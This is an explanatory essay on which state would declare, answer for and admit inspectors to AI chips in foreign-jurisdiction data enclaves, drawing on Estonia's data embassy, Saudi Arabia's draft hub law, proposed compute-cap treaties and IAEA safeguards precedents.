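# Which state answers for AI compute in foreign-jurisdiction data zones under an international agreement

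## Data centres on one state's soil under another state's law

A data-centre enclave is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, that stands on the territory of one state (the host state) while the law of another (the guest state) governs some or all of what happens inside. The operator, the company or public body that runs the machines, may come from either state or from a third. Enclaves began as a way for small states to keep copies of government records somewhere safe. Several governments now want to use them for artificial intelligence, which takes far larger buildings full of specialised chips. If states agreed to limit or monitor the computing power that goes into AI, some state would have to report the chips in an enclave, answer for their use and let inspectors in. It is not obvious which state that would be, and the question did not arise for the early enclaves because they were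 much smaller.

### From Estonia's backup servers to commercial clouds

Estonia set up the first enclave of this kind, in Luxembourg, and called it a data embassy. Some Estonian records, including the land register, exist only in digital form and count as evidence only in that form, according to the OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world*. A power failure could therefore leave the state without proof of who owns what. In 2007, cyberattacks forced Estonia to disconnect from the internet temporarily, and people abroad could not reach its government services. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 then prompted public debate about whether state data would survive a military crisis, Euronews (2019) reported.

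Work on Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg began in 2015. Ministries of the two countries signed a memorandum in November 2016, and the two prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. (The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* dates the facility to 2015, which is the year the project started.) Euronews describes the embassy as a room full of servers, with no diplomats. The room is in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government and holds copies of the population, business and land registers, the official gazette and other systems that the Estonian state needs to function. A 2020 factsheet by e-Estonia, Estonia's showcase for digital government, puts the total at ten strategic datasets. Estonia can also run its most critical services from Luxembourg, according to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*.

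The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects ordinary embassies. In the preamble to their *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, the two states called that convention "not sufficient" as a framework for hosting data and information systems, and they wrote separate rules in its spirit. The premises are inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter them without Estonia's consent. Luxembourg treated the agreement as a treaty requiring parliamentary approval, and the bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), reached the chamber that September. Monaco then made a similar agreement with Luxembourg and launched its e-embassy there in July 2021.

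Bahrain relies on a domestic law rather than negotiating a treaty with each guest, as Luxembourg does. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper* dates the law to 2018. It lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own law to designated cloud environments inside Bahrain, with each provider approved separately. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of data in Bahraini cloud centres that stay under Swiss law. The Forum also notes that a host can put such a statute to use faster than a treaty. Bahrain's arrangement is open to ordinary cloud customers too, whereas Luxembourg's two guests are governments storing their own records.

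### The three hubs in the Saudi draft

Saudi Arabia's proposal combines both routes. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan announced at Davos in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for data embassies. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission, or CST (2025), the kingdom's technology regulator, then opened a draft Global AI Hub Law to public comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The term "AI" appears only in the title, and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) notes that the text uses "advanced technologies" instead.

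A "hub" in the draft is either a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically separate section of one (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). There are three types of hub. The table combines readings by the law firms CMS, Clyde & Co and, for the article-by-article detail, Al Tamimi & Company (*Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, 2025).

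| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | A foreign government, for its sole use | An operator, for itself or its subscribers | Customers of a Saudi-incorporated service provider |
| Who signs | The guest state and Saudi Arabia | The guest state and Saudi Arabia, plus the operator and the Saudi authority | The provider, with Saudi approval; no treaty necessary |
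| Who runs it | The guest state | The operator | The service provider |
| Whose law applies | The guest state's | The guest state's | For customer content, the law of the customer's home state |
| Immunities | For staff, premises, communications, data and equipment, as the treaty provides | Probably the Private Hub terms by default; the wording is unclear | None |

The Private Hub applies the Estonian model on Saudi soil. Its immunities would extend to the guest state's "technology stack", a phrase that Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* quotes from the draft. The phrase presumably covers the chips. The scope of the immunities would depend on the treaty each guest state negotiates. Saudi Arabia would supply protection and resources, and the guest state would take full responsibility for running the hub, including its compliance with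 international law. Although this is the most protected type of hub, Saudi authorities could still intervene in an emergency, in Al Tamimi & Company's reading.

The Extended Hub probably matters more for AI, because a company could use one to train models or sell access to them from Saudi soil under, for example, American law. CST aimed the Extended Hub and the Virtual Hub at large AI and cloud companies. The guest state would have to guarantee that the operator obeys the applicable law and follows international good practice on data protection and cybersecurity. Anything the operator does outside the hub stays under Saudi law unless it gets a specific exemption.

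The firms are less sure about the Extended Hub's immunities. CMS finds that the draft suggests the same or similar privileges but doesn't set them out. Al Tamimi & Company reads the Private Hub provisions as the default, which the parties can vary. If Al Tamimi is right, a commercial operator's server halls could have something close to diplomatic protection, even though they are very different from a room of land registers.

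The term "guest state" fits a Virtual Hub only loosely because this type of hub works differently. The drafters call the country whose law applies the "designated foreign state", and Clyde & Co point out that it does not necessarily sign anything with Saudi Arabia. A Saudi-incorporated provider would get the kingdom's approval, and each customer's content would then come under the law of the country where that customer has its home or is registered. Courts there could issue binding orders about the content, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce them. The kingdom would keep a right to act if it reasonably considered that the hosting could harm Saudi Arabia or any other state.

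Pinsent Masons quote the draft as placing customer content under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the designated state's courts and authorities. Customer content means software, data, text, images and so on, but not the processors, which a Saudi company runs, so the clause does not fully settle who is accountable. A single rack in a Virtual Hub could run jobs under the laws of five countries in one afternoon while the hardware, as far as one can infer from these summaries, stays under Saudi law. Some of those five governments might never have agreed to answer for anything that happens there.

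All three types of hub depend on Saudi consent, which the kingdom could withdraw. The Council of Ministers or its delegate may end any agreement or approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or when the kingdom no longer has diplomatic relations with the guest state. According to Al Tamimi & Company's reading of Article 9, the privileges of Private and Extended Hubs then continue for as long as the bilateral agreement provides, and those of Virtual Hubs continue for 120 days. Reed Smith's shorter summary is consistent with this reading, but Pinsent Masons describe 120 days as the rule for hubs in general, with the option of a longer period in the termination notice. The extra time is for moving data and services to another host. Chips are harder to move than data, so the hardware might well still be in Saudi Arabia when the foreign law stops applying to it.

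As of December 2026, Saudi Arabia's draft hub law appears not to have been enacted. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) described it as not yet enacted in January, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May. CMS's country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), also states that Saudi Arabia has not enacted it. The evidence for the second half of the year is weaker. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), an advisory firm's July survey, does not include the hub law among nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data, but a survey of recent measures could easily omit a draft from the year before. According to Reed Smith, the law would take effect sixty days after publication in the official gazette, so a text published in early December 2026 would not take effect until February 2027.

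### Who else is interested

Plans elsewhere in the Gulf are at an earlier stage. Semafor reported in January 2026 that G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, was pitching "digital embassies" to foreign governments, partly as a cheaper option for countries where land and energy cost more. On 19 January, the United Arab Emirates and India told their officials to explore digital embassies between the two countries "under mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, described the idea as a secure repository for data, according to The Tribune's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'*. The agreement commits neither country to build or host anything. The only states these accounts name as having a signed treaty to host their data abroad are still Estonia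 and Monaco, both in Luxembourg.

The reasons for wanting an enclave have shifted, though. Estonia had wanted a backup of its government's data. At a Davos session the next day, summarised in Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, talked about countries that want AI capacity but lack the water and energy for the data centres. A government in that position wants to use another country's electricity and have its own law apply to the data centre there. The World Economic Forum followed up in May with a framework for such agreements. It mostly concerns trust between host and guest. For example, the framework recommends a joint commission to review audit results, and strict definition and logging of any request for access by the host or by third parties.

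The Forum describes the Saudi and Bahraini models as extending home-country protection from stored data to computing work, so far for non-sensitive data. Saudi Arabia plans more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). Computer Weekly reported in 2025 on a Saudi plan to install "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's AI chips, which would draw 500 megawatts. Fourteen gigawatts is 28 times as much power, enough for something like ten million chips at the same ratio. It is unclear how many of them would be in hubs, but one per cent would be about a hundred thousand. Computer Weekly also reported that analysts and industry insiders expected the hub law to help the kingdom obtain chips that American export controls had kept out of its reach, so enclaves already have a part in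 one existing system for controlling chips.

### Why count chips, and what a cap would limit

"Compute" is the processing power used to build and run AI systems. To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs, which for the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips or more running for weeks or months. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those at almost no cost and send them across a border in seconds. A chip is a physical object that can only be in one place at a time, so chips are almost the only ingredient of AI that an inspector could count in person.

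Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a count could start from their sales records. The World Economic Forum notes that Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, that the Dutch company ASML produces all of the machines for the most advanced lithography step, and that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes more than 90 per cent of the advanced processors. The data centres are also hard to hide. By the Forum's figures, a single training facility may need at least 200 acres, and the largest AI sites may draw up to 19 million litres of water a day.

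This has limits. The Forum expects the running of finished models to grow much faster than training and to spread to smaller sites and phones, where counting would be hopeless. Programmers also get more capability out of the same number of chips each year. Still, the Forum expects frontier training to keep moving onto very large systems, which matter most if the aim is to restrain the most powerful new models.

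A compute cap is an agreed limit, and it could apply to either of two quantities. One is the stock of AI chips that a state may hold. Chips differ in speed, so a limit on stock needs a common unit, and a convenient one is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that came out in 2022. The other quantity is the computation in a single training run, which engineers measure in floating-point operations, the elementary steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. A simple formula connects the two:

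$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is the total computation, $N$ the number of chips, $p$ the peak speed of each chip, $u$ the fraction of that peak the job achieves, and $t$ the running time in seconds. An H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Act puts extra duties on the developer of such a model but does not forbid training runs above the threshold.

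A host state can check a cap on the stock of chips in an enclave more easily than a cap on training runs. It can form a decent estimate of $N$ from customs records, floor space and the electricity supply, without reading any files. The power draw also gives it a rough idea of how hard the chips are working. But it cannot easily tell from outside whether they spent three months on one enormous training run or on a million small jobs for customers. For that it would need the operator's logs from inside the enclave, which are the sort of records that a guest state's immunities would protect.

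As of December 2026, no international agreement in force caps AI compute or obliges states to declare it to one another. Such caps exist only in proposals. Suppose an agreement allowed each party 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a host state had 70,000 of its own and another 50,000 on its soil in a guest state's Extended Hub. Whether either state had violated the agreement would depend on the rule of attribution, which assigns compute to a state. If the rule counted chips towards the state where they are located, the host would have 120,000 and be over the limit. If it counted the hub's chips towards the guest, the host would be 30,000 under the limit, but the guest might exceed its own.

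The agreement's rule on responsibility could make the host state, the guest state, whichever state actually controls the chips, or the host and guest together responsible. It has to cover three jobs, which need not all fall to the same state. The first is declaring the chips, which means formally reporting to the other parties what the state has and where. The second is being accountable if there are too many chips or if someone uses them for a forbidden training run. The third is admitting inspectors, though the host may have promised the guest that host officials will stay out.

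## What the proposed AI agreements say about whose compute is whose

The fullest draft of an agreement to limit AI compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Every covered chip cluster (linked or co-located AI chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents) would have to be in a facility that some state had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so this rule would cover practically any enclave built for AI.

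The draft does not limit how many chips a state may hold, so a host state could not break the agreement just by having too many of a guest's chips on its soil, as it could under a cap on chip holdings. But some state would still have to register the chips, answer for any forbidden training run on them, and admit inspectors. A violation could also happen quickly, since by the draft's figures 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the $10^{24}$ limit in a little over a day.

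### Borders in some clauses, jurisdiction in others

Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement ties AI activity to a state sometimes by geography and sometimes by legal authority. Article I covers both, since each party prohibits the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV refers only to jurisdiction. A party may not carry out a forbidden training run or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so, and it must report monitored runs in advance on the same basis.

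Article V, which covers chips, also applies to clusters "within their jurisdiction". Each party must submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where available. For inspections of suspected sites, Article X instead uses a geographical test, under which "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours.

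Article II defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction". In most places the omission would be harmless, because a state normally has full authority over everything on its territory. It can also make laws for its own companies abroad, but it can't enforce them there without the other state's permission. If a Japanese company owns a data centre in Ohio, nobody would expect Japan to register the chips. In an enclave, however, the host has agreed to give up part of its authority over the building and let another state's law apply there. Both states then have a plausible claim to jurisdiction, and either could plausibly argue that the other should register the chips.

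The drafters probably expected the host state to register covered clusters. Scher and colleagues write in an appendix on finding chips that each country must locate all covered clusters "within its borders", with the help of sales records, interviews and inspections by the domestic authorities. Article V's procedure for international transfers involves a sending and a receiving party, which makes most sense if jurisdiction changes at the border. Under Article XV, a state that leaves the agreement must remove all covered clusters "from its territory" or make them permanently inoperable. This suggests that "jurisdiction" in Article V loosely means territory.

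A lawyer for the host state could reply that Article I names both borders and jurisdictions, so the two must differ, and that Article V leaves out borders. Lawyers do read treaties this way, but the argument relies heavily on one word in a text that no government has negotiated. Scher and colleagues offer their draft as an illustration for experts to revise. The companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

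The choice between the two readings would matter, for instance, if Saudi Arabia ended a hub agreement and the guest's law stopped applying while the chips stayed where they were. The register wouldn't change if Article V follows territory, but thousands of chips would pass from the guest's register to the host's if it follows the applicable law. Article V requires 14 days' notice of any transfer of chips, and inspectors may watch the transfer. But that procedure deals with routing, custody and receipt, and in this case no chips would be shipped.

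In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest that states could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party left the agreement. This would work only if someone could reach the machines, which the immunities of a Private Hub would make difficult. The idea is not in the draft, and Scher and colleagues do not specify who would register such chips.

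### The clauses applied to Saudi hubs

Saudi Arabia's draft hub law is a good test because its types of hub differ so much. The guest government runs a Private Hub itself, while a Saudi company runs a Virtual Hub for customers from many countries. The table gives the most natural reading of each clause for these two types. The readings are inferences, since Scher and colleagues do not discuss the Saudi law.

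| Clause of the MIRI draft | State responsible for a Private Hub | State responsible for a Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Article I: ban on developing superintelligence | Host and guest | Host, and the customer's home state |
| Article IV: limits on training runs, advance reports | Guest | The customer's home state, possibly the host as well |
| Article V: register of chips | Host if territory decides, guest if the applicable law does | Host |
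| Article VIII: ban on helping prohibited research | Host and guest | Every state that plays a part |
| Article X: access for challenge inspections | Host | Host |

For a Private Hub, Article IV is fairly clear about training. The guest government runs the machines, so if it trains a forbidden model there, it has conducted the run itself, wherever the machines are. It is less clear which state should submit the register. The guest knows the serial numbers and how it has wired the chips together, while the host may have seen only some import papers. If the host had to submit the register, it would depend on the guest for new information every 90 days and would have no right to go in and check. It would also have to grant access for a challenge inspection, although it may have promised the guest to keep its own officials out.

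The chips in a Virtual Hub are easy to assign to a state, because a Saudi company runs them on Saudi soil. Training runs are harder to assign. The customer trains the model, so the customer's home state would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation before a monitored run could start. That state might not even know that its company was renting chips in Saudi Arabia. The inspectors who approve the run must be physically present at the training facility, and only Saudi Arabia can let them into the country, so a single run could depend on both governments.

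An Extended Hub, where a commercial operator runs the machines under the guest state's law, could involve three states. Suppose a South Korean company ran one in Saudi Arabia under American law. The company would be an "entity within its jurisdiction" for South Korea because it is incorporated there, for the United States because American law applies inside the hub, and for Saudi Arabia because the hub is on its territory. Each state could in good faith expect one of the others to report the company's training runs. The Saudi draft gives some reason to hold the United States responsible, because the guest state would have to guarantee that the operator obeys the applicable law. But it would owe that guarantee to Saudi Arabia, not to the other parties to an AI agreement.

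A smaller complication is that three eight-chip H100 servers in one building count as a covered cluster, so two guests with small adjoining sections could together have one even if neither would alone.

### A company, an employee and chips in three jurisdictions

Scher and colleagues do address cross-border work in Article VIII, which restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. The article's last note gives the case of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Paragraph 4 covers such cases by barring parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research. The forbidden kinds of help include funding, procuring, hosting, supervising and "providing controlled tools or chips". Presumably, the company's state would have to stop the funding, the employee's state the work, and the third state the hosting.

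Under paragraph 4, a state that hosted an enclave would be responsible for hosting prohibited research there, even if another state's law applied to the research. A guest that supplied the chips would be responsible for supplying them. But paragraph 4 covers only prohibited research. A customer who trained an enormous model by well-known methods would break the limit in Article IV without necessarily doing any research. The host's responsibility would then depend again on whether the customer was within its jurisdiction, although the host might still be responsible under Article I, which bars parties from permitting activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

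The drafters also couldn't simply copy the list into Article V. A ban can bind three states at once, and is probably stronger because any of them can stop the work, but a register needs one entry for each chip. If three states register the same chips, someone has to remove the duplicates, and if each state leaves registration to the other two, the chips are missing from the register. Article V would need a rule that assigns each cluster to one state, and the note to Article VIII doesn't supply one.

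The draft comes a little closer to this question in its treatment of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. A host state, a guest state and the body that runs an AI agreement could also sign a three-way agreement naming the state that registers the chips in an enclave. The parallel is loose, because the difficulty with Taiwan is its disputed status, not the presence of another state's law.

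### American and Chinese inspectors, or an agency's

The two versions of the MIRI draft differ on who the inspectors would be, which could affect how willing a guest state is to admit them. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the parties do the monitoring with their own capabilities, "including intelligence community resources". A Coalition Technical Body coordinates the parties and receives their declarations. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve every monitored training run in writing.

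In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) carries out inspections with its own staff. If the agency does not reply to a report of a planned run or ask for more time within 30 days, the run may go ahead.

If France had a Private Hub in Saudi Arabia, the first version would require it to admit American and Chinese officials, possibly from their intelligence services, to a building for which it had negotiated immunity. France could ask for the reduced physical access that Article VII allows at sensitive sites, where cameras and sensors would do more of the monitoring. Under the second version, it would admit international civil servants, which it might find easier to accept.

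The versions also differ on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Scher and colleagues require consensus in an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own hub abroad, but other guest states could not. The web version requires only a majority of a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no veto, so American and French hubs would be equally open to inspection.

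Both versions share some gaps. The "Party being inspected" has to approve the inspectors, but in an enclave this could mean the host, whose country they enter, or the guest, whose machines they examine. Both versions also allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year "in a given Party's territory", unless the council changes the number. If a country hosted hubs for a dozen guests, a single limit of 20 would cover all those hubs and its own data centres, while each guest would have a separate limit at home, so it would be slightly easier to hide something in a country with many hubs.

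The notes to Article V in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allow large data centres to stay in private ownership as long as "the domestic government and the ISIA" oversee them. Scher and colleagues write "the relevant parties" instead. For a hub in Riyadh, the domestic government is most naturally the Saudi one, while the relevant parties could be the host, the guest or both. Scher and colleagues probably changed the wording because they dropped the ISIA, not because they were thinking of enclaves, but the looser wording leaves more room for enclaves.

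### Territory, ownership and control in other proposals

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap, from 2023, also mixed these tests. It would have had each state report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, without specifying whose hardware or on whose territory. It would also have had states regulate developers under their jurisdiction but negotiate access for independent evaluators within their borders.

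*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries report the location of "their data centers" that house AI chips and keep a registry of who owns the chips and where they are. Inspectors would then check a random sample. The word "their" is no clearer than "jurisdiction", because a guest government's hub could count as its own data centre or the host's. But a registry with separate entries for owner and location would record both facts, and the parties could decide later which fact determined responsibility.

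Scher and Thiergart also argue for concentrating chips in few countries, because an agreement then needs fewer governments to work. For that purpose, they consider the location of the chips more important than who owns or uses them. This makes the host's signature especially valuable. But their argument is about making verification practical, and it doesn't follow that the host should answer for what a guest does with the chips.

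Some of the technology they discuss would also depend on location. A chip could show roughly where it was by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay depends on the distance. Inspectors could learn this way that a chip was in Saudi Arabia, but not which side of a hub's wall it was on or whose law applied there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as involving a "Prover", who tries to show compliance, and a "Verifier", who checks. Under an international agreement, the Prover could be a government, which could constrain private companies "within its territory". For a foreign-jurisdiction data zone, that would be the host state. But the paper's definition of a computing cluster allows the chips to be in many places, as long as a single entity controls them. By this definition, an American company with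 3,000 chips in a Gulf hub and 3,000 in Virginia would have one cluster, and two governments would each have to account for half of it.

Baker and colleagues add that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. That is sensible when the Prover is able to cooperate. But a host state that had promised a guest state immunity might appear to be violating the agreement only because it had no access to the data center.

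*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the widest comparison, sorting the measures in eight proposals by their intended purpose. The eight include those by Scher and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, as well as a 2025 report on verification by Ben Harack and colleagues. Seven have a registry of chip locations, seven have on-site inspectors, and six have challenge inspections. The proposals differ more on limits for training runs. Only four set one, and their bans start at thresholds ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations.

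Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the measures are technically feasible. They set aside the question of who would run the system, along with legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which they accept "may bind earlier than technical limits". This could easily happen with an enclave. By their analysis, satellites can reliably detect a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, but the host and guest states could still argue for months about which of them should have declared it.

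Their analysis shows whose help each detection method would need. Satellites need nobody's permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace over the site, and monitoring electricity use requires the utility's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as a last resort, the operator of a monitored facility could cut the power to every chip from a single point. The airspace over a hub in Saudi Arabia is Saudi, and the electricity would presumably come from a Saudi supplier unless the guest had its own generators. The host could therefore do much of the detection, and perhaps cut the power, without entering the guest's premises.

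## The case for the host state, and IAEA safeguards on foreign-operated facilities

The simplest rule would have the host state declare every AI chip on its soil, including those in enclaves. A chip might have a Dutch owner, an American operator and customers in thirty countries, but at any moment it is in only one country. If each party declared the chips on its own territory, every chip would have one entry in the register. Nobody would need to read a hub agreement or trace a chain of subsidiaries to find out which government had to declare it.

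### One location, several legal claims

International law recognises more than one basis for claiming authority over a data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the territorial principle, which covers conduct that occurs on a state's territory or has substantial effects there, and the nationality principle, which covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they act. The governments of the people whose data a centre holds might also claim authority.

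A data centre's location is easier to establish than its operator. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. They identified the country of every project but could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of them, which accounted for 36 per cent of total investment. An agreement could close much of that gap by requiring operators to identify themselves. An operator with something to hide would be the least likely to comply, but the country hosting its data centre would still be known.

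The host is usually also the state best able to enforce a rule. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that states can more easily impose rules on computing infrastructure in their own territory, because laws aimed at machines abroad are hard to enforce and other governments may contest them. A guest state can't send police into Saudi Arabia, whatever law applies under the hub agreement. The host also controls the land, the visas and probably the electricity.

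If every party had to list the data centres on its territory, the others could check the lists against satellite images. These images show a building, its cooling equipment and its substation, but not who owns the building or whose courts have jurisdiction inside. If a large data centre in Saudi Arabia were missing from the Saudi list, Saudi Arabia would be responsible for the omission and could not reply that France should have listed it.

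Most published counts of national compute already go by location. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres that customers choose between) of six large American and Chinese providers. They sorted the regions by country and found 101 with AI-capable chips in 30 countries, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. A region in Singapore counted towards Singapore, whichever company ran it. Richardson and colleagues name two more studies that compare countries this way, by Pilz and colleagues (2025) and Westgarth and colleagues (2024).

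These counts give the host-state rule less support than their number suggests. Researchers count by location partly because those are the data they can get, and Richardson and colleagues criticise the earlier studies for often equating location with control. In their own data, American companies operate 48 per cent of the projects outside the United States, by investment value. They also quote a Synergy Research Group estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run nearly all the data centres there, counting by operator would raise the American share to roughly 76 per cent (54, plus 48 per cent of the remaining 46). This is very rough, because one figure measures investment and the other capacity. Still, under a cap on chip holdings, the United States would have good reason to prefer a count by location.

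### Territory, jurisdiction or control in nuclear safeguards

The closest working precedent is the inspection system for civil nuclear material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its parties into five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA accepting safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153.

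Under the model agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Any one of the three is enough, which makes it hard for material to fall outside every agreement. But the same material can then fall under two states, an overlap the MIRI draft also allows by mixing borders and jurisdictions. If a Japanese company ran a reactor in Turkey, the fuel would be on Turkish territory and arguably under Japanese control. The clause has no rule for which of the two states should report it.

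The model agreement's rule on international transfers settles most such cases, and it usually settles them in favour of territory. Suppose that South Korea sent reactor fuel to Turkey:

1. South Korea would notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepared the fuel for shipping. The notice would give the expected quantity, the dates, and the point at which Turkey would take over responsibility.
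2. IAEA inspectors could measure the fuel and put seals on it, but they could not delay the shipment.
3. Turkey would send its own notice no later than the day it took over, and inspectors could check the fuel when the plant unpacked it.
4. Responsibility would pass at the point the two governments had chosen, and at the latest when the fuel reached its destination. The agency would then end safeguards on the fuel under South Korea's agreement and apply them under Turkey's.

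Under this procedure, one state is responsible for the material at each stage, and the IAEA records the handover. Responsibility does not depend on who owns the fuel, and a state does not become responsible merely because fuel crosses its territory or travels on a ship under its flag.

Notice is compulsory for shipments above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to uranium closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is

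$$m_{\text{eff}} = m \times e^2$$

where $m$ is the weight in kilograms and $e$ is the enrichment, the fraction of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. At 4 per cent enrichment, typical of reactor fuel, it takes 625 kilograms to make one effective kilogram. At 90 per cent, it takes about 1.2. The H100-equivalent does a similar job for AI chips.

An AI agreement could copy the transfer rule with few changes. The MIRI draft already requires 14 days' notice before chips move, and the nuclear rule would add a latest point at which responsibility passes to the receiving state. Under the same rule, if Saudi Arabia ended a hub agreement and the guest's law stopped applying, the chips would stay on the Saudi register, where they had been since they arrived, because they would not have crossed a border.

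### Foreign owners at Akkuyu and Gronau

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, owns the Akkuyu nuclear power plant on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. As the model agreement is worded, Turkey still has to account for and report the plant's Russian fuel, because the plant is on Turkish territory and responsibility for the fuel passes to Turkey on arrival at the latest. If Russia later took the spent fuel back, Turkey would notify the IAEA again. If the fuel would not be under IAEA safeguards in Russia, Turkey would also have to arrange for Russia to confirm the transfer within three months of Russia accepting responsibility for the fuel.

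Akkuyu is an easier case than an enclave. Russia is a nuclear-weapon state, so Article III does not oblige it to put its civil nuclear material under safeguards, and it has no duty to report that competes with Turkey's. Turkish law also still applies at the plant, and Turkey's nuclear regulator licenses the reactors. Akkuyu therefore supports only the narrower point that foreign ownership doesn't relieve a host of its duty to declare.

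Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, enriches uranium for customers, which is more like renting out computing power. An electricity company sends Urenco its uranium, pays for the enrichment and receives the enriched product. The British and Dutch governments are among the owners of Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany, and some of the uranium there belongs to customers in other countries. Under the transfer rule, uranium from a South Korean customer would become Germany's responsibility by the time it reached the plant, and South Korea's again by the time it returned. South Korea would not have to report what happened to the uranium while Germany was responsible for it.

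Germany is party to a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community. Euratom collects the plants' nuclear material accounts and reports to the IAEA. A host state could likewise remain responsible for an enclave's chips while another body, perhaps even the guest government, prepared the accounts.

Enrichment plants also contain secrets, such as centrifuge designs that would help anyone trying to build a bomb. The model agreement lets inspectors study especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, instead of the state sending it to the IAEA. A guest state that worried about its chips and code could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

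### Whose agreement applies at Zaporizhzhia

Russia controls the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, although the territory legally belongs to Ukraine. Russian forces seized the plant, Europe's largest, on 4 March 2022. That October, President Vladimir Putin decreed its transfer to Russian jurisdiction under a Russian state enterprise. Ukraine rejected the decree as unlawful. *Four Years of Nuclear Piracy* (Castelli and Alkış, 2026) describes the authority to license and run the plant as contested ever since.

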